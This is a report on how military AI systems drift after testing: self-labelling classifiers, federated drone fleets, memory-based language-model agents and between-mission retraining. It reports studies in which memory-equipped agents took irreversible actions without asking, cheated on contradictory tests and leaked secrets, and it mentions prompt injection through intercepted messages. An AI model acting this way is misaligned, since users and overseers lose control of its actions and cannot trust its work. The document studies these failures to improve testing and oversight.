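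They first measured how much rotation a network could handle without further learning. They trained it on 80 images rotated by 0 to 10 degrees and tested it on 1,000 others. It identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. If it had labelled its own training data at those angles, 78% of the labels would have been wrong.

They then built a system of several networks. A program called the manager combined the networks' answers, giving more weight to networks with better trust scores. These scores included the gap between a network's two highest class scores and the similarity of the new image to the network's training images. The software added images to the training data when it had labelled them confidently, and grouped uncertain images into clusters for retraining.

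Goodman and colleagues trained this system on rotations of 0 to 20 degrees and then gave it images at larger and larger angles. When the angle changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When it changed slowly, a version that retrained and quickly replaced its old training data stayed accurate well outside its original range. Self-labelling probably explains the difference. A network that can classify digits at 20 degrees can label most of those at 25 degrees correctly, learn from them, and then label those at 30. If the angle jumps too far, most of the new labels are wrong, so retraining on them doesn't help.

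It is unclear how slow the change has to be, because the paper gives a step of 10 degrees for the fast trials and steps of 5 to 20 degrees for the slow ones. Each result is also an average of only three runs. Successfully following a slow change can itself cause forgetting. A system that followed a 6 through a 180-degree rotation would still call it a 6, but it might then call an upright 9 a 6 too.

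The most useful part of the design for a military programme is that each network has two sets of weights. The dynamic set keeps changing as new data arrive. The reserved set stays the same until the software replaces it with the dynamic set, which it may do only under these conditions:

1. A human supervisor approves, or somebody has set the "human approval required" switch to False.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
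3. The current weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and somebody has told the system to maximise performance.

When the switch is on, a person decides whether each new version goes into use, much as in supervised retraining, but when it is off, the system replaces its own weights. The code and starting weights are the same either way, so a configuration record that listed only those would not show which kind of system a ship was using. The record would have to include the switch's setting, and probably who is allowed to change it.

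The second condition is hard to enforce because nobody can directly measure accuracy on live data, as Goodman and colleagues acknowledge. The system uses its trust scores as a proxy. In the experiments, confidence rose and fell with accuracy. But self-labelling can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as the step from 0.62 to 0.64 shows, so a monitor that relies on confidence may approve a system that has learned a mistake from its own labels. The researchers partly guarded against this with a fixed set of test images that checks for forgetting. They deferred the experiments on predicting failures and certifying the system to later work.

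### Fleets that drift apart

Two drones may leave the factory with identical weights, but if one trains itself over snow and the other over farmland, they will soon give different answers for some images. If each disagrees with the tested version on 4% of images, they could disagree with each other on as many as 8%. An operator who knows how one drone behaves may be wrong about the next, even though both have the same name and original version number.

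Testing suffers as well. If 40 drones have each trained themselves, a test of 300 trials per drone takes 12,000 trials.

Some developers want the drones' models to differ. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Software* (2026), a brochure from a Swedish company that sells model-training software to armed forces and industry, argues that a model trained on averaged data loses the patterns that matter at each site. The Swedish defence-industry association SOFF lists "per-node model personalisation" among the features of the company's platform. But Scaleout also warns of fleets in which nobody can trace which model each unit was running, how recent it was or what it had trained on.

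Keeping a record of the weights after every update is possible but takes some effort. One popular small detection model occupies about 10.7 megabytes. If a drone updated the model once per second and saved a full copy each time, it would produce about 77 gigabytes in a two-hour flight. That would fit on a cheap disk, but the drone couldn't transmit it over a weak radio link, and investigators would lose the record if the drone crashed and they couldn't recover the wreck. Saving the starting weights and every training example might take less space, but engineers would then have to reproduce the updates exactly.

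### Federated training

Federated training lets the drones learn from each other without sending their footage anywhere. It usually works in rounds:

1. A central server sends the same model to every drone or ground station.
2. Each one trains the model on its own data.
3. Each one sends back the changes to its weights.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more influence to units with more examples, and sends out the new model.

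Suppose a weight starts at 0.800. Two drones with 100 examples each change it by +0.03 and +0.01, and a third with 200 examples changes it by −0.01. The average change, weighted by number of examples, is +0.005, so the new value is 0.805. None of the drones had that value, so the averaged classifier is a new version that nobody has flown or tested, even if every drone's own classifier worked well.

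Sending a model instead of footage can greatly reduce radio traffic. According to Ultralytics, Scaleout trains on hundreds of gigabytes of field footage but sends a model of about 10 megabytes. At one megabit per second, sending 200 gigabytes would take more than 18 days, while sending the model would take less than a minute and a half. Sending only updates also keeps secret footage where the unit recorded it. An attacker can in principle reconstruct training images from the updates, but Scaleout researchers report in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* that this often fails in realistic settings.

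Averaging reduces divergence, but it can dilute the most valuable update. If one drone out of 40 meets a new kind of camouflage and all the drones have equal amounts of data, its update makes up only 1/40 of the average. The fleet would learn about the camouflage slowly unless the server counted that drone's update more heavily, which would also amplify any mistakes in it.

Lost connections complicate this further. Scaleout advertises that a drone "continues learning" if it loses its signal mid-mission, and that its updates merge automatically when it reconnects. By then, the rest of the fleet may have moved from version 12 to version 15. The drone calculated its changes for version 12, so they may have a different effect when the server adds them to version 15. Somebody could test each merged version before the drones use it, but the fleet would have to wait for each update.

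### Testing how a system learns

The weights will change after testing, so Haigh argues that testers must validate the learning process instead of the final model. They should measure the system's accuracy, how quickly it learns, how much data it needs, how stable it remains, and whether it correctly estimates its own uncertainty.

Testers could treat a whole mission as one trial. They load the approved weights, replay several hours of recorded or simulated footage, let the classifier update itself as it would in flight, and count the mission as a failure if it does anything unacceptable. They then restore the approved weights before replaying a different mission, which keeps the trials independent because each one starts from the same point. After 300 missions without a failure, they could be 95% confident that the chance of failure per mission is at most 1%, provided that real missions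 resemble the replays.

This works only if the drones in service also go back to the approved weights before each mission. If they carry their changes forward, the fortieth mission starts from weights that the testers never started from. To cover that case, the testers would have to replay operations of 40 missions and count each operation as a single trial.

Resetting discards some of what the drone has learned, but the loss may be small. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested methods that adapt image classifiers during use, running them on very long sequences of gradually changing pictures. All but one of the established methods eventually performed worse than a classifier that never adapted. Short tests would have missed this decline, because the methods often helped at first. A simple alternative that reset to the original weights at regular intervals did as well as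 the best established method or better.

Learning speed involves a similar trade-off. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 1, the wrong guess in the first example raises the score only from 0.622 to 0.625. The system would be much slower to reinforce its own mistakes, but also much slower to learn the new radar mode that Haigh worries about.

### Do fielded systems do this?

Claims that military AI learns in combat are common, but most describe something other than online weight updates. Confirming such an update in service would require evidence that the system changes its own weights while in use and that an armed force relies on it outside trials.

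The Aegis Combat System, which controls the radar and missiles on many US Navy warships, is in service and its weights change often, but people make the changes. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) states that Aegis "learns from every mission" and describes how specialists at a company centre ashore analyse mission data and use it to produce new weights files. This takes hours or days, whereas older software updates took weeks or months. Lockheed Martin and the Navy are developing equipment to process the data on the ship, which the company expects to make learning almost immediate.

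According to Lockheed Martin (2026), operators on the ground at the RIMPAC naval exercise in the summer of 2026 labelled new underwater sounds, retrained the model in a submarine-hunting system called SensorMAX in under five minutes, and sent the update to helicopters in flight. The weights changed in the middle of a mission, but the helicopter did not train itself, and people supplied the labels. In *AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*, Fabey reports a company engineer's statement that in an earlier trial the system cut the time to initial detection by seven and a half minutes, against an expected five. That figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. The engineer believes SensorMAX is ready for real operations, but the Navy is not discussing immediate plans for new anti-submarine technology.

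Scaleout's publicity makes the strongest claims. Its brochure describes a drone that keeps learning without a signal, and its website states that its software enabled drones "to learn and operate" in the Arctic at a 2026 demonstration with BAE Systems Bofors. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, which draws on a company statement, covers a partnership that aims to improve models in the field. Ultralytics, whose models Scaleout uses, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. A computer on the ground selects useful frames, an operator labels them, the ground computer trains the model, and the drones then receive the new version. Scaleout's software may well be able to train on a drone too, but in the procedure Ultralytics describes, the drone depends on a person and a ground computer to learn.

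Electronic warfare has the best reason to update weights during operations, because an aircraft may have only seconds to deal with a signal it has never met. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a project on learning jammers in 2010, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare*. The article, written some 15 years after the project began, still describes jammers that adapt to new threats from moment to moment as something engineers expect to produce. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* examines the technologies the US Air Force would need to create such a capability. TWZ's *Electronic Warfare System On Air Force F-16 Gets Capability Update In Flight* covers a 2021 flight in which the service sent new software to a fighter in the air, so the change did not come from learning on board.

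| System | Status | Where training happens | Where the labels come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis | In service | Company centre ashore | Specialists process the data |
| SensorMAX | Demonstrated at an exercise | Ground station | Operators |
| Scaleout's drone software | Demonstrated; vendor claims on-board learning | Ground computer, in the most detailed account | Operators |
| Learning jammers | Research and development | On the aircraft, as an aim | Observed effects of jamming |
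| Navy deck tracking | Simulation | Within the system | The system's own guesses |

None of these accounts confirms that a fielded military system updates its own weights in use. The German research institute GIGA still says, without qualification, that machine-learning systems "evolve unpredictably during deployment". That warning would be fair for a system that trained itself on unlabelled data, but it is wrong about a frozen classifier and does not fit Aegis, where people prepare each new set of weights.

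The public record could easily be incomplete, because outsiders are least likely to hear about jammers, the kind of system most likely to update itself. Armed forces keep the details of jammers secret because an enemy who knew how one learned could mislead it. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that armed forces are also increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones.

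## Language-model agents that adapt through context and memory

A planning agent can behave very differently from one day to the next without a weight update, because its language model receives different text along with its orders. For instance, if the prompt contains three situation reports in an unusual format, the model will usually write the fourth in the same format, even though no engineer has trained it to.

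### How a fixed model learns from examples

Language models do this largely through attention. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. For each position in the text, an attention layer calculates how relevant the earlier positions are and combines information from them, giving more influence to the more relevant ones. The model's weights determine how the layer calculates relevance, but the result also depends on the text.

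In a simplified version called linear self-attention, this calculation can give exactly the same answer as a step of training. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3 with its partner missing. Training would fit a one-weight model, y = wx, to the examples. If w starts at 0, both predictions are 0. With half the total squared error as the loss, the slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One gradient step at a learning rate of 0.2 gives

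w = 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

and the model predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

The attention layer reaches the same answer without calculating w:

1. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives relevance scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6.
2. It multiplies each example's output by its score and adds the results: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30.
3. It multiplies the total by 0.2, a constant that its weights supply, and outputs 6.

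Both methods multiply the same numbers in a different order. The layer's weights do not change, and nothing the layer computed from the prompt remains once the prompt is gone. If the examples had been (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer would have output 9.

A model can learn this procedure in training, without engineers building it in. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports experiments in which a single linear layer, trained on many small regression problems, performed identically to one step of gradient descent, even on data unlike its training data. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that no such layer can do better than that step on problems of this kind.

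But the learning rate is set during training, so it doesn't suit every prompt. Given the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), the layer in effect calculates a weight of 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4 and answers 12, but the right answer is still 6. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), earlier experiments showed that several layers can improve on plain gradient descent by correcting such errors.

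The one-layer result shows that fixed weights can contain a procedure for learning, so a tester who has confirmed that the planning agent's weights are unchanged still can't tell how it will respond to its next order. The result doesn't show that the agent performs gradient descent as it reads. A full language model has dozens of layers, its attention converts the relevance scores into proportions that add up to 1, and it learned from text instead of pairs of numbers. The 2025 paper also questions whether plain attention is suited to learning from context in general tasks. When the agent reads about gunfire in a valley, it may simply use the fact without fitting anything.

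### What survives the end of a session

An agent loses much of what it picks up from its context when a staff officer closes the session and the software clears the context. The next session starts from the same state the last one started from, so testers can handle this kind of adaptation fairly easily by treating each session as a fresh trial. An agent with persistent memory carries information from one session into the next, so its sessions are no longer fresh trials.

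Information can also disappear during a long session. When the context gets too long, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a small test with coding agents in which the first compaction dropped every fact the researchers had planted. When the software automatically put facts back into the context from a separate store, the agents kept receiving all ten through 138 compactions. Agents that had to decide when to consult a memory store almost never did. Halfway through a day's work, a planning agent could therefore lose an instruction to avoid a village, even though an intact copy remained in a store it never consulted.

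### The memory cycle

The planner's note about small-arms fire in the northern valley can start a cycle. Suppose the note came from a patrol that came under fire near a bridge on Monday afternoon, and the agent left the bridge and the time out of the note to save space. On Thursday, the software retrieves the note because it resembles the new order, and the agent plans a route through the south. After the mission, the agent saves another note, "southern route worked well".

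The last step can make the change reinforce itself. After ten missions, the agent may have ten notes favouring the southern route and no recent information about the north, where the shooting may have stopped since. Every note is true, but together they make the southern route look much better than the evidence warrants.

Some agents also rewrite their notes, merging many episodes into general lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that these lessons were often faulty even when the original experience was useful. Other agents accumulate contradictory notes. If engineers repair a damaged bridge, notes about the damage and the repair may both stay in memory. Richard and colleagues point to research in which agents could not tell which of two such notes was authoritative.

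How much a note affects an agent's behavior depends on the software around the model. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent decided when to remind the main agent of earlier information. On average, this worked better than showing the main agent the whole memory at every step. The wording of notes also matters. *Decision Context* (2026) describes software that turns past corrections into direct rules. On the developers' own benchmark, agents followed the rules about 95% of the time, compared with 12% and 15% for two existing memory systems. A software update that changes only how notes are presented could therefore make an agent nearly always follow a note it had mostly ignored.

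Besides notes, an agent can save a skill, such as a script for calculating fuel, and run it again weeks later. If the script assumes a full tank, every later plan that uses it will make the same assumption. An agent can also retrieve other people's documents, including the enemy's. Because a language model processes instructions and information as one stream of text, a hidden command in an intercepted message may change the plan. When somebody connects the agent to a new tool, such as another unit's supply database, the agent gains actions and information that it did not have when testers examined it.

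### The same agent with and without memory

To find out whether memory changes behaviour, researchers give the same model the same tasks and vary only what it remembers. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no memories of their user, neutral memories, or memories of a personal preference irrelevant to the task. In one of its 105 scenarios, a user who likes to skim novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue. The agent should choose "comprehensive" checking, but remembering this preference might lead it to choose "quick".

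They tested eight models from six developers and counted how many critical settings became worse than their no-memory values. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the settings got worse with neutral memories, and 38% to 83% got worse with the irrelevant preferences.

Those are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues refined the scenarios to produce as large an effect as possible. Some of the effect came from words that appeared in both the memory and the tool, such as "economy" in a memory about travel and in a tool's settings. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove these overlaps, the excess over neutral memories fell from 74 to 63 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 43 to 18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

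The study also shows how an old memory can become harmful when an agent gets a new tool. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 10% as having settings that a personal preference might shift. When they tested a sample, they were able to make a preference shift a setting in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. For example, a stored note that a commander dislikes delay might be harmless until somebody connects the planner to a tool that lets it skip a check.

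Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied what happens as an agent's memory grows. When they ran an email agent on messages from Enron, the American energy company, its violations rose as the company approached collapse. Violations also rose for an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Simply counting violations over time would therefore have misled them about the effect of memory.

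They therefore saved copies of the memory at regular intervals and gave the agent the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting it save anything from the test. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory handled the same request safely and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved memory. In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate reached 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that keeps only recent material.

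One type of violation came from summaries. In one example, the software condensed two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure that was in none of the original records. A planning agent could similarly combine the fuel use of two vehicles into an estimate that is wrong for a third.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose some of their test requests because those requests had caused violations in a pilot, so the trend is more informative than the rates. Randomly chosen requests produced lower rates but the same upward trend. Agents that work directly on a developer's computer also exposed passwords and similar secrets more often as the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless, unrelated history. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none of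 the agents flagged the problem.

Deterioration can be sudden. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60 of its accumulated experience. A test that ended at round 50 would have missed the collapse. An operator may also miss a gradual decline, because *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) warns that an agent may keep answering fluently and confidently while its memory loses the exact values that matter.

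In the studies so far, researchers mostly supplied the experiences that the agents remembered. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let agents write their own notes during ordinary, harmless work and then gave them new tasks in a fresh session. They mainly tested Anthropic's Claude models. The results below are among the largest, apart from the one for Fable 5:

| What happened earlier | What researchers measured later | Model | Without notes | With notes |
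| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User said to stop asking for confirmation during minor clean-up work | Irreversible actions in high-stakes coding tasks without asking the user | Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 81% |
| Same | Same, in everyday-life tasks | Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% |
| User had suffered from uncritical feedback | False criticism of sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Agent correctly updated outdated software tests | Cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the specification | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
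| Same | Same | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Liang and colleagues rated 93% of the 599 notes the agents wrote about permission as broader than the user's original instruction. But when they gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the raw transcript instead of a note, the rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%. Better notes would solve only part of the problem, because agents also misapply accurate records.

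A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer. The cheating rate rose by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 45 points for the stronger Opus 4.8, and 1 point for Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison.

Memory can also improve an agent's performance substantially, which is why militaries want it. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry. In one task, the same model passed 1 of 10 checks in one run without memory and 4 in another, but passed all 10 in each of four runs with memory. The test favoured the runs with memory, because the researchers took the correct answers from the memory store. *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can infer a user's habits. The best memory systems raised one model's accuracy by 20 percentage points on decisions about food and 13 on travel. On finance, the model did worse with each of the eight memory systems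 than without memory.

None of these studies tested a military agent, and the variation between tasks makes it unwise to apply their percentages to one. But they are strong evidence that changing only an agent's memory, while its weights stay fixed, can change its behaviour enough to affect whether a tester would pass it.

### An unchanged system on a ship's watch

Richard and colleagues use a hypothetical scenario to describe how such a change could escape notice at sea. An agent maintains the shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It chooses which sensors to consult and carries the picture from one watch to the next, so that each relieving officer inherits an up-to-date version. It passes on its own inferences along with its observations, without marking which are which.

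Suppose a slow radar contact appears at 02:00 without an identification signal. The agent infers from the contact's speed that it is a fishing boat and saves that conclusion. At 04:00 the relieving officer sees the label "fishing vessel". Because the contact now seems harmless, the agent stops asking patrol aircraft to look at it, so no new information arrives that could correct the label. By the next handover at 08:00, two officers have accepted the label and it looks well established, although nobody has seen the boat.

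Throughout the night, configuration control shows the same model, the same software and the same version number. Nothing triggers a new test.

Human watch teams also pass on guesses as facts, but a relieving officer can ask the outgoing one how they know that the contact is a fishing boat. The agent could answer that question reliably only if its software had recorded where the label came from.

### What is public about military agents

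It is hard to tell how close real systems are to this scenario. The best-known American programme is Agent Network, the set of targeting-support agents that the Department of War launched in June 2026. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the programme with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The programme builds on work by Palantir, whose technology underpins the Maven Smart System used for targeting analysis, and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI systems.

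The department's AI website, ai.mil, describes the programme's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The department has promised rigorous testing and oversight during development and fielding, but neither its announcement nor its website mentions memory. Agents that scan intelligence continuously probably need some record of what they have already reported. That record could be an ordinary database with little effect on their judgement, or a growing collection of notes like the planner's.

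Other programmes are similarly unclear. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that a US Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Lawrence's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) covers Project Griffin, a planned set of agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders. An agent that learned to ignore a false alarm could save the Army a lot of work, but it might also ignore a real intrusion that looked similar.

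The public record therefore doesn't confirm that any fielded military agent has the kind of persistent memory the researchers tested, though it suggests that the armed forces would struggle to keep track if many agents had it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that staff can build their own agents, that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

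These agents are likely to appear in headquarters and ground stations before they appear on small drones. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years.

### Is context only input?

A developer could argue that none of this changes the system, because the language model is a function that turns text into text. A calculator gives different answers to 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 without learning anything in between. On this view, the planner's notes only lengthen the input, and the function in service is still the one that testers examined.

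This is correct as mathematics, but the same reasoning would imply that an online weight update does not change the system. A computer runs an image classifier by applying a general program for multiplying and adding numbers to a picture and a file of weights. One could call the weights an input to that program and conclude that the system stays the same however much they change. No tester would accept this, because the tests used one particular weight file. If the planner was tested with an empty memory, those tests provide just as little evidence about a planner with six months of notes.

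Testers could try to vary the agent's memory, as they vary the weather. But even with only 100 possible notes, each present or absent, the agent could have 2¹⁰⁰ different memories, or about 10³⁰. Testers would have to sample them, and would need some idea of which notes the agent is likely to write. Unlike the weather, the notes also depend on the agent's earlier decisions, so testers would need to examine long sequences of tasks as well as single orders.

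The calculator comparison also fails because a person using a calculator enters the whole question, whereas a commander enters an order and the software adds notes that the commander may never see. If an identically worded order produces a different plan on Thursday than it did on Monday, the system has changed from the commander's point of view. A stored note can influence the software as an order would, even though nobody gave one. Dabas and colleagues found a sign of this in one model, Meta's Llama 3.3, where memories of a user's preferences shifted internal activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to act on those preferences.

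The argument is much stronger for context that the software clears after each session. If a staff officer gives the planner an unfamiliar map, the planner faces new conditions, much as a frozen classifier does in snow, and it starts the next session unchanged. Persistent memory also has one advantage over changed weights, which is that people can read and delete it. In the work on Magnolia, errors in the memory store spread into the agent's later behaviour, and correcting the store repaired that behaviour without changing the model.

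### Keeping the tests relevant

Resetting the memory is the simplest remedy. If the planner starts every session with the memory that testers gave it, the test results apply to its starting point again. But the reset also erases the report of gunfire in the northern valley, so the planner will plan a route through the valley on Thursday unless somebody enters the report again. The reset must also remove every copy of the erased information, including notes that the agent has passed to other agents or saved in a shared database, or the information may return.

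Engineers can keep the memory and test numbered snapshots of it, using the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. Each snapshot is a fixed version that configuration control can record. If 40 randomly chosen test orders produce no unsafe plan, the 95% upper bound on that snapshot's failure rate is about 7%. A unit could let the planner use only the latest snapshot that had passed and hold back newer notes until the next test. Urgent news, such as an ambush an hour ago, would then have to go into the order itself, where the commander would see it.

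Reading the notes would take less work, but it isn't a reliable substitute, since Liang and colleagues found that the breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. Automatic screening also has limits. Dabas and colleagues tried filtering out irrelevant memories and warning the model about them, but neither fully solved the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the model responds. It caught at least 97% of violations in the two office simulations, but its scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false.

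It would help the officer on watch if the software attached to each note the time, the sensor or document it came from, and whether the agent observed or inferred it. The label on the radar contact would then read "fishing vessel, inferred from speed at 02:00". The software has to record these details when it creates the note, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later, but Richard and colleagues report that few systems do. An agent can still misuse a note whose source is recorded correctly. In the main experiment by Dabas and colleagues, the memories plainly stated their personal context, and the models still applied them to professional tasks.

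If the agent has saved a false note, engineers can roll its memory back to an earlier snapshot, but this also deletes anything useful saved since and can't undo a plan that a unit has already carried out. Removing only the false note preserves the rest, but engineers first have to find it. With 30 notes, they could rerun the order 30 times, leaving out a different note each time. If two notes cause the problem together, there are 435 pairs to try. Each trial also needs repeating because the model's answers vary. Engineers would then have to find every summary and plan that drew on the false note.

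Ordinary software can block some dangerous actions whatever the agent's memory contains. For example, it could block any plan from being sent to a drone until a commander has approved it. A note reading "no need to ask for confirmation" would not remove that step, because the software, not the language model, enforces the rule. This works for actions that engineers can specify in advance, but it would not stop the planner from drafting a poor route that the commander then approves.

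To detect changes nobody anticipated, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent, with the model, settings and starting memory that testers approved. Engineers periodically give the copy a sample of real orders and compare its plans with those of the agent in service. Some plans will differ by chance, so engineers first need to know how often two runs of the copy produce different plans. Suppose two runs of the copy choose different routes for 10% of orders, while the fielded agent and the copy choose different routes for 15%. A gap of that size could easily be chance in a sample of 200 orders, but almost certainly not in a sample of 2,000.

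A real difference between the plans doesn't show which is better. The reference copy has no notes about the gunfire, so it may send the drone through the northern valley, in which case the fielded agent's different route is better. An experienced planner would have to review a sample of the differences. The copy also needs the same sensor and database information that the fielded agent received. Engineers can record that information and play it back, but if the copy sends a query that the fielded agent never sent, they will have no recorded answer. And the comparison works only while the original model remains available. A force that rents its model can't count on that, because the vendor may replace it.

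## Human-supervised retraining between missions

When a vendor replaces the planning agent's language model, the unit receives a finished model that someone else trained. The hypothetical drone's image classifier changes in much the same way if engineers retrain it between missions. Its weights stay fixed during each flight, but by the end of a campaign the drone may be flying with a classifier that the original testers never examined.

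Armed forces want to retrain quickly because an enemy can change its camouflage in days. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues argue that the Australian Army should be able to modify its robots and their software between engagements. They think adapting them during contact with the enemy is unrealistic with current technology.

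### The retraining cycle

Suppose the enemy paints its trucks white for the winter and the classifier starts to miss them. The engineers respond in seven steps:

1. They collect footage from the drones after landing and select frames that might be useful.
2. People label the objects in those frames.
3. The engineers train a candidate, meaning a possible new version, on the new images mixed with older ones so that it doesn't forget what it learned before.
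4. They run regression tests, in which the candidate repeats the tests that the current version passed.
5. Somebody with the authority to do so approves or rejects the candidate.
6. If the candidate passes, the ground crew installs it on every drone and enters the new version number in the configuration record.
7. The crew keeps the old version and can reinstall it if the new one causes trouble. Engineers call this rollback.

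Labelling is slow. Hale (2026) reports in *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. One person watching for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all, so software has to choose most of what people label. If it chooses only frames with borderline scores, it will skip a white truck that the old classifier scored at 0.05. The engineers therefore also need some frames chosen at random, so that a person reviewing them on the ground can find trucks that neither the classifier nor the operator noticed in flight.

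The test images need similar care because consecutive frames of video are nearly identical. A candidate that trained on one frame will probably get the next one right, which inflates its test score. Engineers can avoid this by using each flight for either training or testing, but not both.

Rolling back to the old classifier removes the new problem but brings back the known failure to detect white trucks. The crew also has to restore the detection threshold used with that classifier.

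Because all the training happens on the ground, the operator works with one known version of the model throughout a mission. If the drone misidentifies something, investigators can load that version and run the same frame through it again.

### A better average can hide a regression

Suppose the engineers test both versions on the same 10,000 images. The old one gets 9,200 right and the candidate gets 9,400, so accuracy rises from 92% to 94%. An approver who sees only those two figures will probably sign. Comparing the versions image by image gives a fuller picture:

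| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The candidate corrected 500 mistakes and made 300 new ones. If the new mistakes are scattered among blurred images of many kinds of object, the update is probably worth having. But suppose 240 of them are ambulances labelled as military trucks, which could easily happen because the engineers have just trained the candidate on hundreds of white trucks.

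If the test set contains 400 ambulances and the old version got 380 right, the candidate gets only 140 right, assuming it corrected none of the old mistakes. Accuracy on ambulances has dropped from 95% to 35%, even though overall accuracy has improved. The drone will now propose most of the ambulances it finds as targets. The operator can still reject them, but has learned from months with the old version that the drone rarely makes this mistake.

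With 400 ambulances in the test set, testers would have found the problem easily. With only four, the same deterioration would have added two or three errors to a total of about 600, and nobody would have noticed. Showing that the error rate on ambulances is at most 1% would again take about 300 ambulance pictures without a mistake.

They can't demand this for everything. If they check 50 kinds of object separately and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect two or three false alarms with every update. It makes more sense to decide in advance which mistakes are intolerable and collect enough images to test for those.

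Small losses can add up over many updates, so the engineers should compare every candidate with both the previous version and a fixed reference, such as the version that went through the original operational test.

### When updates arrive faster than test results

Now suppose the engineers produce a new version every 24 hours and install it immediately, while the regression tests take 36 hours. The test team can handle one version at a time:

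| Version | Installed at hour | Replaced at hour | Test results at hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 2 | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| 3 | 48 | 72 | 108 |
| 10 | 216 | 240 | 360 |

The test results for version 1 arrive 12 hours after the drones have stopped using it, and those for version 10 arrive five days after they have stopped using it. If the tests show that version 10 mistakes ambulances for trucks, the drones will already have flown with it for a full day, and later versions may have inherited the fault.

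A second test team would stop the backlog from growing, because testing could start on each new version as soon as it arrived. But the results would still come 12 hours after that version had left service.

The engineers would have full test results before installing an update only if they delayed installation. With two teams, they could still install an update every day, but each one would be 36 hours old. With one team, they could install an update every 36 hours and would have to skip about a third of the candidates. In both cases, the white trucks would go undetected for longer. The engineers could also run a short set of tests for the worst mistakes before installation and the rest afterwards, with the old version ready for rollback. That would protect the ambulances, but the drones would fly with a partly tested classifier for a day.

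These numbers are close to what some soldiers want. West and colleagues say updates should ideally follow within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, and propose a system that can generate, validate and deploy one within 24 to 72 hours. They suggest a specialist unit could install updates daily. A 36-hour test would fit the slower end of that schedule but would be too long for a 24-hour update.

More computers can shorten a test that runs images through a classifier, but not a flight trial that needs snow, daylight and a row of parked trucks.

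### Ukrainian drones

West and colleagues describe a case from mid-2022 that closely resembles the white-truck example. Ukrainian reconnaissance units were using small drones that could identify Russian forces on the ground, and the Russians responded with new camouflage and decoys that confused the software. Ukrainian soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer technical teams, who retrained the model. The drones received a software patch "within days" and could detect the Russian positions again.

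The account omits the exact interval, the accuracy before and after the patch, and the name of anyone who approved it. West and colleagues see this informality as both an achievement and a danger. Units that arrange their own modifications may skip quality checks, and two units with different volunteers may end up with incompatible versions of the same drone.

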